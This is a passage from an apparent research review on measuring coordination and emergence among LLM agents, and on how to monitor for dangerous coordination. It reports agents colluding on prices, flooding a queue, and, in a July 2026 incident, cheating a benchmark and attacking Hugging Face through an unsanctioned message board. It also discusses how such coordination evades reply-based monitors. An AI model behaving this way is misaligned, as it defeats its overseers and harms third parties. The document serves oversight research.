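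Given the instructions of these simulations, six current models correctly identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases and rated 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents toward the result. The second figure is rough because the models' ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings (an average kappa of 0.49 on 33 simulations). Only 14 simulations met all six requirements.

The team then reran five simulations with changes.

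| Simulation | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | "Balanced" groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on accurately | Messages lost their meaning faster |
| Following the majority | Discussion instead of a count of others' answers | Agents changed their answers less often |
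| Network growth | Conversation instead of a list of friend counts | A few agents still had many links |

The paper's summary, that group effects "often vanish or reverse", overstates these results. A third of the agents still believed the fake news, and the network result still held. In the majority experiment, the discussion may also have made it less clear how many others disagreed, which would reduce switching even if agents were just as willing to follow a majority.

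The result on friends and enemies needs to be compared with chance. A group of three counts as balanced if all are friends, if all are enemies, or if two friends share an enemy. If relationships are mutual, five of the eight possible patterns are balanced, so random relationships would be balanced 62.5% of the time, slightly more than the 60.7% in the original simulation. If two agents can view each other differently, only 5 of 64 patterns qualify, or 8%. Whether 60.7% was evidence of a group effect therefore depends on whether relationships in the simulation were mutual.

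Separate tests of each change in that simulation showed that making the agents interact had a negligible effect, while hiding the theory behind the experiment lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points. The agents apparently recognised a textbook theory and behaved as it predicts. Their shared knowledge of the experiment was thus a common cause of their behaviour, and an observer could have mistaken its effect for group dynamics.

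When researchers tell an agent that ten peers chose A, *The PIMMUR Principles* does not count this as interaction. That is sensible if the researchers made up the number. But the paper also faults the original network simulation for showing agents friend counts that earlier agents' choices had produced. By the counterfactual test, those agents did affect each other.

Agents that recognise the experiment do less damage to a comparison between arms. If agents with and without contact read the same instructions, they should recognise the experiment about equally often, and the difference between the arms still measures the effect of contact. The comparison fails if only the contact arm's instructions reveal the purpose, as a line about how many peers agree might. The six requirements do not include a no-contact arm. The audit found interaction in 92.6% of the simulations, but it counted any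 simulation in which one agent's output could reach another, whether or not anyone had measured the effect.

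## Information-theoretic tests of group coordination

Switching off contact between agents can show that they affect one another, but not that they coordinate, meaning that they fit their actions together so that the outcome depends on the combination. Some researchers look for coordination using information theory, which measures how much one thing helps to predict another. These measures need only a record of what each agent did, so in principle they also work when researchers can't switch contact off.

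### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

An agent that votes yes or no with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. One that votes yes 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one that always votes yes has zero entropy.

Mutual information is the entropy that two records have in common:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

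If two agents each vote yes half the time and always agree, each vote takes one bit to record on its own, and one bit is also enough to record both, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if they always disagree, because either vote still reveals the other, and it is zero if they vote independently. Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, but it doesn't show which agent influenced the other, and a shared instruction can produce dependence as easily as contact between the agents can.

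### Transfer entropy

To add a direction, Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed transfer entropy. It measures how much A's past improves a prediction of B's next action when one already knows B's own past. With one step of past for each agent,

T(A→B) = H(Bₜ₊₁ | Bₜ) − H(Bₜ₊₁ | Bₜ, Aₜ),

where the bar means "given". Schreiber tried it on the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient. Mutual information with a time delay was almost the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was mostly higher from heart to breath. Schreiber conceded that both could be responding to a common trigger.

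The same problem arises with agents. Suppose a site's feed promotes either trading or philosophy each day, at random. Agent A writes about the day's subject, and agent B, which works from a day-old copy of the feed, writes about it a day later. A's posts then predict B's perfectly, and T(A→B) is 1 bit, although neither agent has read the other. Anyone with a record of the feed can include it in both terms of the formula, which reduces the result to zero. Outsiders can't do this for the owners' prompts on Moltbook, because they have no record of them.

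A shared trend alone can make independent agents appear to interact. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) trained simple learning programs in two games and paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. The agents acted largely at random at first and gradually became less random. The usual test compares a pair's transfer entropy with values from shuffled data and should wrongly flag about 5% of such pairs as interacting, but it flagged 100% in one game and 99.95% in the other.

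An agent's actions partly reveal its stage of training, so they help predict the actions of any other agent at the same stage. Shuffling the whole series removes this trend, so every real pair scores higher than the shuffled data. When Papadopoulos and Psannis shuffled only within short blocks of training time, the error rates fell to 5.25% and 5.50%, though the rate was still 9.8% in a version with four learners. Forums can have similar trends, for example when owners move to a new model over several weeks, so researchers should shuffle posts only within short periods.

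*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) raises a different objection to transfer entropy. Suppose A tosses a coin each round, and B's next bit records whether A's and B's last bits differed. The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, but A's last bit alone reveals nothing about B's next one. The information comes from both bits together, yet transfer entropy attributes it to A. If a third agent C records whether the coins of two others differed, the transfer entropy from each of them to C is zero, although together they fully determine what C does.

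### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to tell such cases apart, called partial information decomposition. It splits what two agents' actions X₁ and X₂ reveal about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy.

Redundancy is the information about an outcome that each of two agents carries by itself, unique information is what only one of them carries, and synergy is what they carry only together. An agent's mutual information with the outcome is its unique information plus the redundancy. James and colleagues point out that transfer entropy mixes unique information with synergy.

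At one extreme, two agents copy the same random bit from an instruction file, and the outcome is that bit. Each agent alone provides 1 bit of information about the outcome, and both together still provide 1 bit, so redundancy is 1 bit, while unique information and synergy are zero. This requires no contact between the agents, and a shared model can have the same effect as a shared file.

In the second case, each agent tosses its own coin, and the outcome is whether the two coins differ. One coin alone gives no information about the outcome, since the other is equally likely to match it or not. The two coins together determine the outcome, so the synergy is 1 bit.

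The agents in the second case need no contact either. They could toss their coins in separate rooms, because the synergy comes entirely from an observer's choice to ask whether the coins differ. Synergy is more interesting when the outcome is something the agents do later. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two agents. In each round, each agent picks a bit that looks like a fresh coin toss, but whether the two bits differ stays the same from one round to the next 90% of the time. Neither agent's bit alone predicts anything about the next round, but the two bits together give 0.53 bits of information about the next pair.

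Agents that chose independently in each round could not produce this pattern. Something must be coordinating the two accounts, but it could be a single script that controls both.

### Riedl's tests

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this theory into tests for groups of language-model agents. The first looks at pairs. Let Xᵢ and Xⱼ be what two agents do in one round, and let F be what the two of them do in the next. Then

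Synᵢⱼ = I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; F) − I(Xᵢ; F) − I(Xⱼ; F) + Redᵢⱼ.

Redundancy comes back in at the end because the two middle terms subtract it twice. The group's score is the median over all pairs.

The second test needs a signal V that describes the whole group, such as its total error. It compares how well V predicts its own next value with the sum of what the n agents predict individually:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

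If S is positive, the group's state carries information about its future that the individual agents, added up, do not.

Riedl also calculates how much three agents jointly reveal about the next value of V, and how much more this is than the most informative pair among them reveals. The first quantity shows how closely the agents' behaviour is tied to the group's result, and the second shows whether that link depends on more than two agents at a time.

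### A guessing game without messages

In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't exchange messages or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many agents are in the group.

Agents that all reason alike will usually fail. Suppose ten agents' guesses must sum to 87. If all ten guess 8, the sum of 80 is too low, and if all ten then guess 9, the sum of 90 is too high, so they can alternate forever. They could succeed if seven guessed 9 and three stayed at 8.

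Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the instructions recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona condition added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin. In the third condition, Riedl gave agents personas and also told them to think about what the others might guess and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Riedl then ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

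For the tests, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from every guess, so a positive number means the agent contributed more than its share. The sum of these numbers, V, is the group's error. Riedl then recoded each value in every series as high or low.

One kind of shuffle swaps guesses among agents within a round, which keeps each round's sum the same but breaks up any lasting roles the agents have. Another kind disrupts the order of guesses over time. A group's corrected score is its original score minus the median score of its shuffled versions.

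| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group-signal test, corrected and with time trend removed | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that groups in all three conditions are capable of emergence, but that only those told to think about others act as an integrated unit. Agents in that condition also differed most consistently from one another in how much they contributed. Even so, three agents together provided no more information about the group's error than the best pair among them. Riedl infers that the agents aligned with the common feedback, which made the group stable but "informationally redundant".

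The evidence from the group-signal test is weaker than the p-values in the table suggest. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed it at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The combined result across groups can still be significant if many groups score slightly above their shuffled versions, but it is little evidence about any particular group. Among the other models, the combined result was significant for the larger Llama and Qwen3, but not for Gemini or the smaller Llama.

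### Success needed both

Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group would hit the target, but their interaction did (0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl calculates that each increased the benefit of the other by 27%. This makes sense because, with a target of 87, all the agents need to work out that they should choose about 8 or 9, which is redundant information, but they also have to coordinate so that some choose 8 and others 9.

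The finding is plausible but far from secure. It rests on one moderately small p-value in a paper with dozens of tests, and Riedl did not report the same analysis for the other models. The regression uses only the first ten rounds, because groups that fail play longer and so have more time to develop synergy. Ten rounds give nine observations of how agents change from one round to the next, and the pairwise test spreads these over 16 possible combinations of present and future, even with only two values per agent. The instructions had no significant effect on how often GPT-4.1 groups succeeded, although they changed how the agents coordinated.

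### Coupling without conversation

Riedl's agents affected one another without exchanging messages. One agent's guess changes the sum, the sum can change the feedback, and the feedback changes what the others guess next. This counts as interaction under the counterfactual test, even though a reply network of the group would be empty. Votes on a forum can link agents in the same way.

But the feedback is also a common cause, because all ten agents read the same words at the same time. A replay could separate this effect from the agents' influence on each other. If the agents received recorded feedback from another group with the same target, any remaining synergy would not come from that influence.

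Riedl approximates such a baseline with simulated agents that mechanically guess the midpoint, and the results depend heavily on it. With this baseline and guesses divided into three levels instead of two, pairwise synergy was significant only among agents told to think about others (p = 0.025). Removing a straight-line time trend instead gave the opposite result, with significant synergy in the plain and persona conditions but not among agents told to think about others (p = 0.991). Riedl attributes the second result to sparse data. If so, sparse data should also limit confidence in the first.

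Agents can get a positive score without any link between them. Suppose eleven agents each vote yes or no at random, then repeat their votes in the next round without having seen any others. The majority in the first round predicts the majority in the second perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. A single agent's first vote matches the second majority 62% of the time, which gives 0.044 bits, or 0.49 bits when summed over all eleven. Over many such pairs of rounds, the group-signal test would subtract this sum from the 1 bit and give the agents a score of 0.51 bits.

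It is unclear whether Riedl's shuffles rule this out, because Riedl describes the time shuffle in two ways. In the main text, it preserves each agent's own dynamics and breaks the alignment between agents. The eleven voters would score no higher than data shuffled this way. In the appendix, it moves blocks of rounds for all agents together, which disrupts each agent's dynamics but keeps the agents aligned within a round. The voters would easily score higher than data shuffled that way. A test for coordination needs the first kind of shuffle, with a different shift for each agent. The shifts should also be short, because the guesses settle down as a game goes on.

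### Choosing a measure of redundancy

For two agents, partial information decomposition gives three equations for four unknown quantities, so researchers must choose a measure of redundancy before they can calculate the other three. Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two agents provide about each possible outcome, then average over outcomes. A simpler measure, minimum mutual information, takes the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Riedl mostly uses the first and checks some results with the second.

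Both measures compare only amounts of information, not what the information is about. Suppose two agents never interact, and each repeats its own last choice 90% of the time. Each agent's last choice carries 0.53 bits about what the pair will do next, and both together carry 1.06 bits. Intuitively, all of this is unique information, since each agent's last choice predicts only its own next choice. But both measures count 0.53 bits as redundant because the two amounts are equal. That leaves no unique information, so the remaining 0.53 bits are counted as synergy. Riedl's pairwise test would therefore find synergy between two agents that only repeat their own habits.

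This could matter for the Qwen3 results. Those agents often got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others might be doing, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they found themselves re-evaluating it more than once. An agent that follows this rule is easier to predict from its own past. In all three conditions, Qwen3 had by far the strongest evidence of pairwise synergy among the four additional models.

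*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture redundancy and proposes a different one. A natural requirement, called the identity axiom, is that when the outcome is just the two agents' choices side by side, redundancy should equal the mutual information between those choices, so two independent agents would have none. But *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure for larger groups can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's own axioms while keeping every term nonnegative. Researchers disagree about which of these requirements to drop.

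The choice of synergy measure affects the result even in very simple cases. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) calculate synergy for an outcome that occurs only if two independent agents both say yes. A measure based on what can be disclosed without revealing either agent's answer gives 0.31 bits, while minimum mutual information gives 0.50 bits.

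Redundancy enters the formula for Synᵢⱼ with a plus sign, so a measure that overestimates redundancy overestimates synergy by the same amount. Riedl calls minimum mutual information the conservative option because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but the formula implies that this tendency makes it less conservative. Riedl and Rosas give better advice, which is to report a second measure that could disagree with the first and to check the software on cases with known answers.

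### Large groups and negative scores

The number of terms in the decomposition grows rapidly with group size. There are 4 terms for two agents, 18 for three and 166 for four, and Riedl and Rosas consider a full decomposition impractical for six or more. Analyzing only pairs keeps the calculation manageable but can miss coordination among three or more agents. For example, if an outcome depends on whether an odd number of three agents vote yes, and all three vote at random, the votes of any two give no information about the outcome. On a large forum, even the number of pairs becomes unmanageable. The 120,811 agents that posted in Zerhoudi and colleagues' Moltbook data form about 7.3 billion pairs.

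The group-signal test avoids the decomposition, but a negative score is inconclusive because the test subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. Suppose all ten members of a group carry the same 0.1 bits about its next state, and the combination of their actions carries another 0.5 bits. Together they carry 0.6 bits, but the individual amounts add up to 1.0, so the score is −0.4 despite the 0.5 bits of synergy.

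*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back what the formula subtracted too often. The first correction adds n − 1 times the information that all n agents share. In the example this is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 bits, which raises the score to the correct 0.5. Further corrections deal with information that only some of the agents share, but they take increasing amounts of computing time. All of the corrections require a measure of redundancy, and there is still disagreement about how to define it.

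Short records also lower the score. After ten steps, two unrelated series that each take two possible values will appear to share about 0.07 bits on average by chance, so subtracting ten such terms lowers the score by 0.7 bits. Riedl corrects for this with smoothing and with the shuffled data, but the corrected scores are harder to interpret. With two levels, the score can't exceed 1 bit before correction, yet Riedl's corrected scores run from −4.2 to 4.9. The highest ones must come from games whose shuffled versions had very negative scores, presumably because those games ended after a few rounds. A positive corrected score means that a group scored higher than its shuffled versions, but not necessarily that it predicted its future better than its members' predictions added together.

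### From numbers to text

Riedl's agents produced numbers, which are easy to sort into high and low. Posts are much harder to categorize. A researcher could, for example, record only whether each post mentions trading, but the tests would then miss coordination on other subjects.

In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) use a language model to estimate the probabilities, which lets them keep the full text. For each message, they measure how well the model predicts the words from the whole conversation, and again with one speaker's earlier messages blocked. The difference, in bits per token, is a form of transfer entropy.

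In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, information transfer was 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the other person and only 0.05 in the opposite direction. In recordings of a type of counselling, the therapist's influence on the client's words was about twice as high in poor sessions (1.62) as in good ones (0.76), so a strong influence on what someone says next is not a sign of a good exchange.

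Goodall and colleagues also applied the decomposition to student essays, treating two premises as the sources and the claim they support as the outcome. The premises shared an average of 0.63 bits per token about the claim, compared with 0.12 for randomly combined texts, and they had 0.32 bits of synergy. The whole minus the sum of the parts fell from −0.34 with two premises to −1.41 with four. Each extra premise repeated much of what the others had contributed, just as extra agents with the same information would.

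This method is the most promising of these tests for a forum because it could measure how much a reply depends on a particular earlier comment while taking the rest of the thread into account. But it has the same weaknesses as transfer entropy. Goodall and colleagues state that a causal reading is valid only if no hidden factor shapes what both parties write and the conversation doesn't drift over time. On a forum, the method would therefore need the usual comparison with substitute messages from similar agents.

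### Whether emergence should mean synergy

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They complain that people now use the word without a common standard, for a new ability in a language model, a team of agents that beats a single agent, or a person and a chatbot that do better together. Their criterion would at least make such claims comparable. It would also rule out the most common false positive in agent populations, in which thousands of copies do the same thing because they started the same.

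Emergence has other definitions. According to the philosopher Mark Bedau, a property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the parts only by simulating them step by step. Strong emergence, a more controversial idea, requires a whole to have causal powers that its parts don't account for, even though the parts completely determine the whole. An earlier theory of causal emergence compares the effects of intervening on the whole with the effects of intervening on the parts. Rosas and colleagues object that this theory makes assumptions that real data rarely meet. Their approach works with observational data, but "cause" then means only that one thing helps to predict another, so hidden common causes remain a problem.

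The naming game is a difficult case for Riedl and Rosas because the agents reached their shared letter by responding to each other, which most people would call emergence. But once a group has settled, any one agent's choice reveals the choice of all the others, so the information about the group's letter is entirely redundant. The settled convention therefore fails their synergy criterion, although there may have been synergy while it was forming.

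The criterion is also too weak if synergy alone is enough. Two coins tossed in separate rooms have 1 bit of synergy about whether they differ, and nobody would call that emergence. Riedl and Rosas first present synergy as necessary for emergence, but when they discuss people working with AI, they write that the criterion "requires only" that synergy be above zero. They accept that the result depends on what counts as a part, an outcome and a time step, and they ask researchers to justify these choices. A researcher who tried enough combinations of these choices would probably find synergy in almost any group.

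Riedl and Rosas anticipate the objection that simpler statistics would do. They reply that nobody has to calculate the full decomposition, because it is mainly useful as a vocabulary for what simpler tests capture. This more modest claim is convincing, because ten agents that all do the same thing may look as organised as ten that divide up a task, and the terms "redundancy" and "synergy" distinguish the two cases. That distinction is a reason to report both quantities, but it doesn't justify reserving the word "emergence" for one of them.

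In Riedl's experiment, the condition that told agents to think about others had the smallest share of groups with significant pairwise synergy, and a third agent added no information beyond what the best pair provided. The groups that seemed most coordinated did so mainly because of redundancy, so by the proposed criterion they had the weakest claim to be emergent. Riedl and Rosas nonetheless cite the experiment as evidence that telling agents to think about others shifts a group toward "synergy dominance".

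## Which measures could warn of dangerous coordination

Agents can do harm together without any synergy. If a thousand agents all send the same request at the same moment, they can overload a server, even though any one of them would be enough to predict what the rest do. Someone watching a population of agents for danger has to look for three different risks:

- Joint planning. Agents exchange messages about what to do and then act on them.
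- Coordination through traces. An agent leaves something in a shared place, such as a file or a price, and other agents later act on it without addressing anyone.
- Acting alike. Many agents do the same thing because of a common cause, without any contact.

Joint planning is the only form of dangerous coordination that needs to look like a conversation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments relevant to joint planning and to other forms. In a pricing game, three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs each tried to maximise their own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public listings board. In another experiment, agents that shared a job queue flooded it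 with automated requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

The price matching is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because agents with the same costs and the same way of reasoning might choose the same price without reading anyone's listing. A run with the listings hidden would settle the question, but Anthropic doesn't report one. In a separate project, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave a branch of their code exactly the same name, so identical choices alone don't establish that agents copied each other.

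*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of a common cause more cleanly. Groups of nine agents chose between services, and at most eight requests per group could succeed. In some groups all nine agents received the same random number, while in others each received a different one. Both conditions used the same numbers and prompts overall and differed only in the grouping. With two of the models, agents chose each service at about the same rate in both conditions, but groups that shared a number left more capacity unused, a problem that checking agents one at a time could not have revealed.

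A measure of synchrony would find it. Let K be the number of agents that take some action in a given period, and let pᵢ be how often agent i takes it. Then

S = Var(K) / Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

S is the variance of K, the number of agents that act, divided by the variance K would have if the agents acted independently. It averages 1 if they do act independently. If nine agents each act half the time but always together, K is either 0 or 9. Its variance is then 20.25, compared with 2.25 under independence, so S is 9.

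### The July 2026 incident

All three risks played a part in an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where the task is to break into programs using a specified flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

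Before the agents in the incident interacted, many of them had the same reason to look for a way to cheat, because an estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks were impossible. About 95% of the agents involved also ran on the same model. They then noticed traces of each other's ordinary work on a shared system. After that, one of them posted a request for help, and within three hours 53 agents had written 1,188 messages.

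METR sorted the messages by the conventional words with which agents began them.

| Type of message, 7–13 July | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as assignments, plans and vetoes | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The agents also shared 5,161 files. The 5% figure for coordination is probably too low, because an agent can phrase an assignment as a request. Even so, someone searching the board for plans would have found mostly agents sharing what they had learned.

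METR also tried to measure how much reading messages changed what agents did. A language model identified the messages that each agent had read and substantially responded to, then scored each reading from 1 to 5 by how much the agent changed what it was doing. Influence was highly concentrated in a few messages, and the highest-ranked one was a bundle of code. This is the most direct field measure of change after contact so far, because it draws on the agents' reasoning as well as their posts. But the scores are a model's opinion of what made an agent change course, and there was no comparison with an agent that had not read the message.

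The clearest case of reuse came on 11 July. One agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and another reproduced the result and posted it. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

Some apparent copying was independent invention. An agent created the first personal mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. Another agent set one up about five hours later because the main list had become too long, and METR thinks this second agent had not seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying came later, when an agent inspected a new mailbox and made its own in the same form minutes afterwards. A count of mailboxes over time would have combined independent invention and copying into one smooth curve.

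The agents also divided the work. One agent inherited an earlier agent's notes and gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. But when METR analysed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, or access to the scorer. METR did not check these labels closely, but they suggest that more agents joined because of a shared motive and a promising discovery than because of orders.

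Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. The 90% figure therefore can't be used to predict how readily ordinary agents would join an attack.

How much the coordination added is also uncertain. METR believes the group reached milestones no single agent would have reached, partly because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task. But in an Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum found about as many software flaws per unit of computing as agents working separately, when compared on the same code. The agents in that experiment didn't depend on each other's findings, whereas agents carrying out an attack with many steps have much more to gain from sharing.

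### Why low reciprocity is no reassurance

On a large site, even a group that plans by conversation would barely change overall reciprocity. The Moltbook reply network of Zerhoudi and colleagues has 1,151,825 arrows, of which 37,710 are reciprocated. If 20 agents planned an attack and each replied to all the others, they would add 20 × 19 = 380 arrows, all reciprocated, and raise the site's reciprocity from 3.27% to 3.31%. Finding such a group would require searching for small clusters with unusually dense mutual contact, and this search would also turn up many harmless clusters.

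Agents that coordinate through traces may produce no replies. *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* (Lacsina, September 2026) describes one such case, a small wiki where agents passed each other test answers.

Reuse of another agent's information may therefore be the earlier sign. An agent can use a finding as soon as it reads it, but a mutual exchange needs at least two messages, and a joint plan usually needs many more. On the July board, an agent posted information relevant to everyone's task within an hour of the first message. The attack began more than two days later. METR did not calculate reciprocity or compare the first reuse with the first mutual exchange, so it is an inference that reuse came first.

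When agents are meant to work alone, a single confirmed message between them is enough reason to investigate, because the expected number is zero. Measures of reuse matter more on forums and in shared workspaces, where messages are normal.

### The measures against each risk

In this table, E marks cells based mainly on evidence from an experiment or incident, and R marks cells based on reasoning.

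| Measure | Joint planning | Coordination through traces | Acting alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | High within the group, almost invisible across a large site (R) | Can be zero (E) | Can be zero (E) |
| Thread depth | May be unavailable, since the July board had no reply function (E) | Can be zero (E) | Can be zero (E) |
| Uptake | Early sign, if the log includes what agents wrote (E) | Best sign, if the log also includes what they read (R) | Absent, but identical choices can look like it (E) |
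| Change after contact | Strong sign, as when agents switched to the attack (E) | Strong sign, if the log includes what they read (R) | False alarm if the contact and the common cause coincide (R) |
| Synergy | May rise when agents divide up work (R) | May rise when agents divide up work (R) | Low, with high redundancy (R) |
| Synchrony | Late sign, once most agents have joined (E) | Weak if agents arrive at different times (R) | Best sign (E) |

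Every synergy cell in the table is based on reasoning, because the existing tests used guessing games and similar tasks, not dangerous behaviour. Synergy also seems a poor early warning, since it needs long records and depends heavily on how researchers define redundancy.

Synchrony can be misleading even where it works best as a measure. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks some outside process shut them down, but on an activity chart this could look like a joint decision to withdraw.

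No single measure covers all three risks. The most useful pair is probably uptake, for agents that pass information to each other, and synchrony, for agents that never make contact.

### Worse results without a plot

Contact and division of labour can also make results worse when no agent intends any harm. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each made up of a project manager and eight programmers running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

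Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and about 5 or less for the other two. Each figure comes from about 30 runs per arrangement. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task therefore did not predict its result on the other.

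Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and nobody looks after the whole. They had a language model label whether any agent in a run tested the complete program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the single agents' average advantage. But the labelling model was given each run's final result before it read the transcripts, so it may have searched less thoroughly for good behaviour in runs that ended badly. It had to support every label with a quotation, which limits this problem. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

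The programmers in the basic team had no way to message each other, so a network of their replies would have been empty. Adding a group chat improved the sepsis score by 12.5 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program improved the score by 26 points, and adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points.

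In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings. In one arrangement, a single agent served everyone. In the others, each person had their own agent, with or without a way to send messages. The researchers usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario, with up to five models. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

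| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Queue for releasing code (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | – |
| Clinic calendar (urgent patients booked in time, displaced patients rebooked) | 84% | about 70% | 81% |

Messages helped agents share the computing budget but made the clinic's results worse. The clinic team without messages did better by 11.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 14.0). This is the best evidence in either study that contact itself can do damage, since the two teams differed only in whether agents could message each other. Both teams could read shared patient notes, and Opus 5 did better with the notes alone than with both notes and messages. However, one of the five models did slightly better with messages.

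The fourth setting shows that counting messages can be misleading. Personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. In 94–99% of completed team runs, the agent that finalised the order had been sent the request, but the request was in its input at that moment in only 47–67%. Agents honoured 56–68% of requests that were in their input and 19–36% of the others. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases while blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun unchanged.

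A search for plots would miss all of these failures. More useful warning signs would be the number of messages an agent has not read when it takes an irreversible step, and the number of problems that some agent notices but none tries to fix.

### False alarms

Dangerous coordination is presumably rare, which makes even a good test produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of agents involved in dangerous coordination and 1% of all other agents. On a platform with a million agents, 100 of them involved, it flags 90 of the 100 and 9,999 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged agent is really involved is

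90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%.

The same monitor would do far better in a setting like OpenAI's tests. METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but if there were 40,000, the 1,200 on the board made up 3%. The monitor would flag 1,080 of the agents on the board and 388 that were not on it, so 74% of its alarms would be correct. It therefore makes sense to concentrate monitoring where agents have a strong motive and the means to cooperate, such as security tests with impossible tasks.

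A second test can help, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose it confirms 80% of the real cases on the large platform and 1% of the false alarms. That leaves 72 real cases and 100 false ones, so 42% of the remaining alarms are correct. But if a new instruction file has made thousands of agents act alike, their similar behavior may trigger both tests. If the second test confirms half of the false alarms, about 5,000 remain and only 1.4% of alarms are correct, which is hardly better than with the first test alone.

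Classifiers produce false positives when looking for rare behaviour. METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening. The search returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If p is the chance that an alarm is correct, a response is worthwhile when

p × harm prevented > cost of the response.

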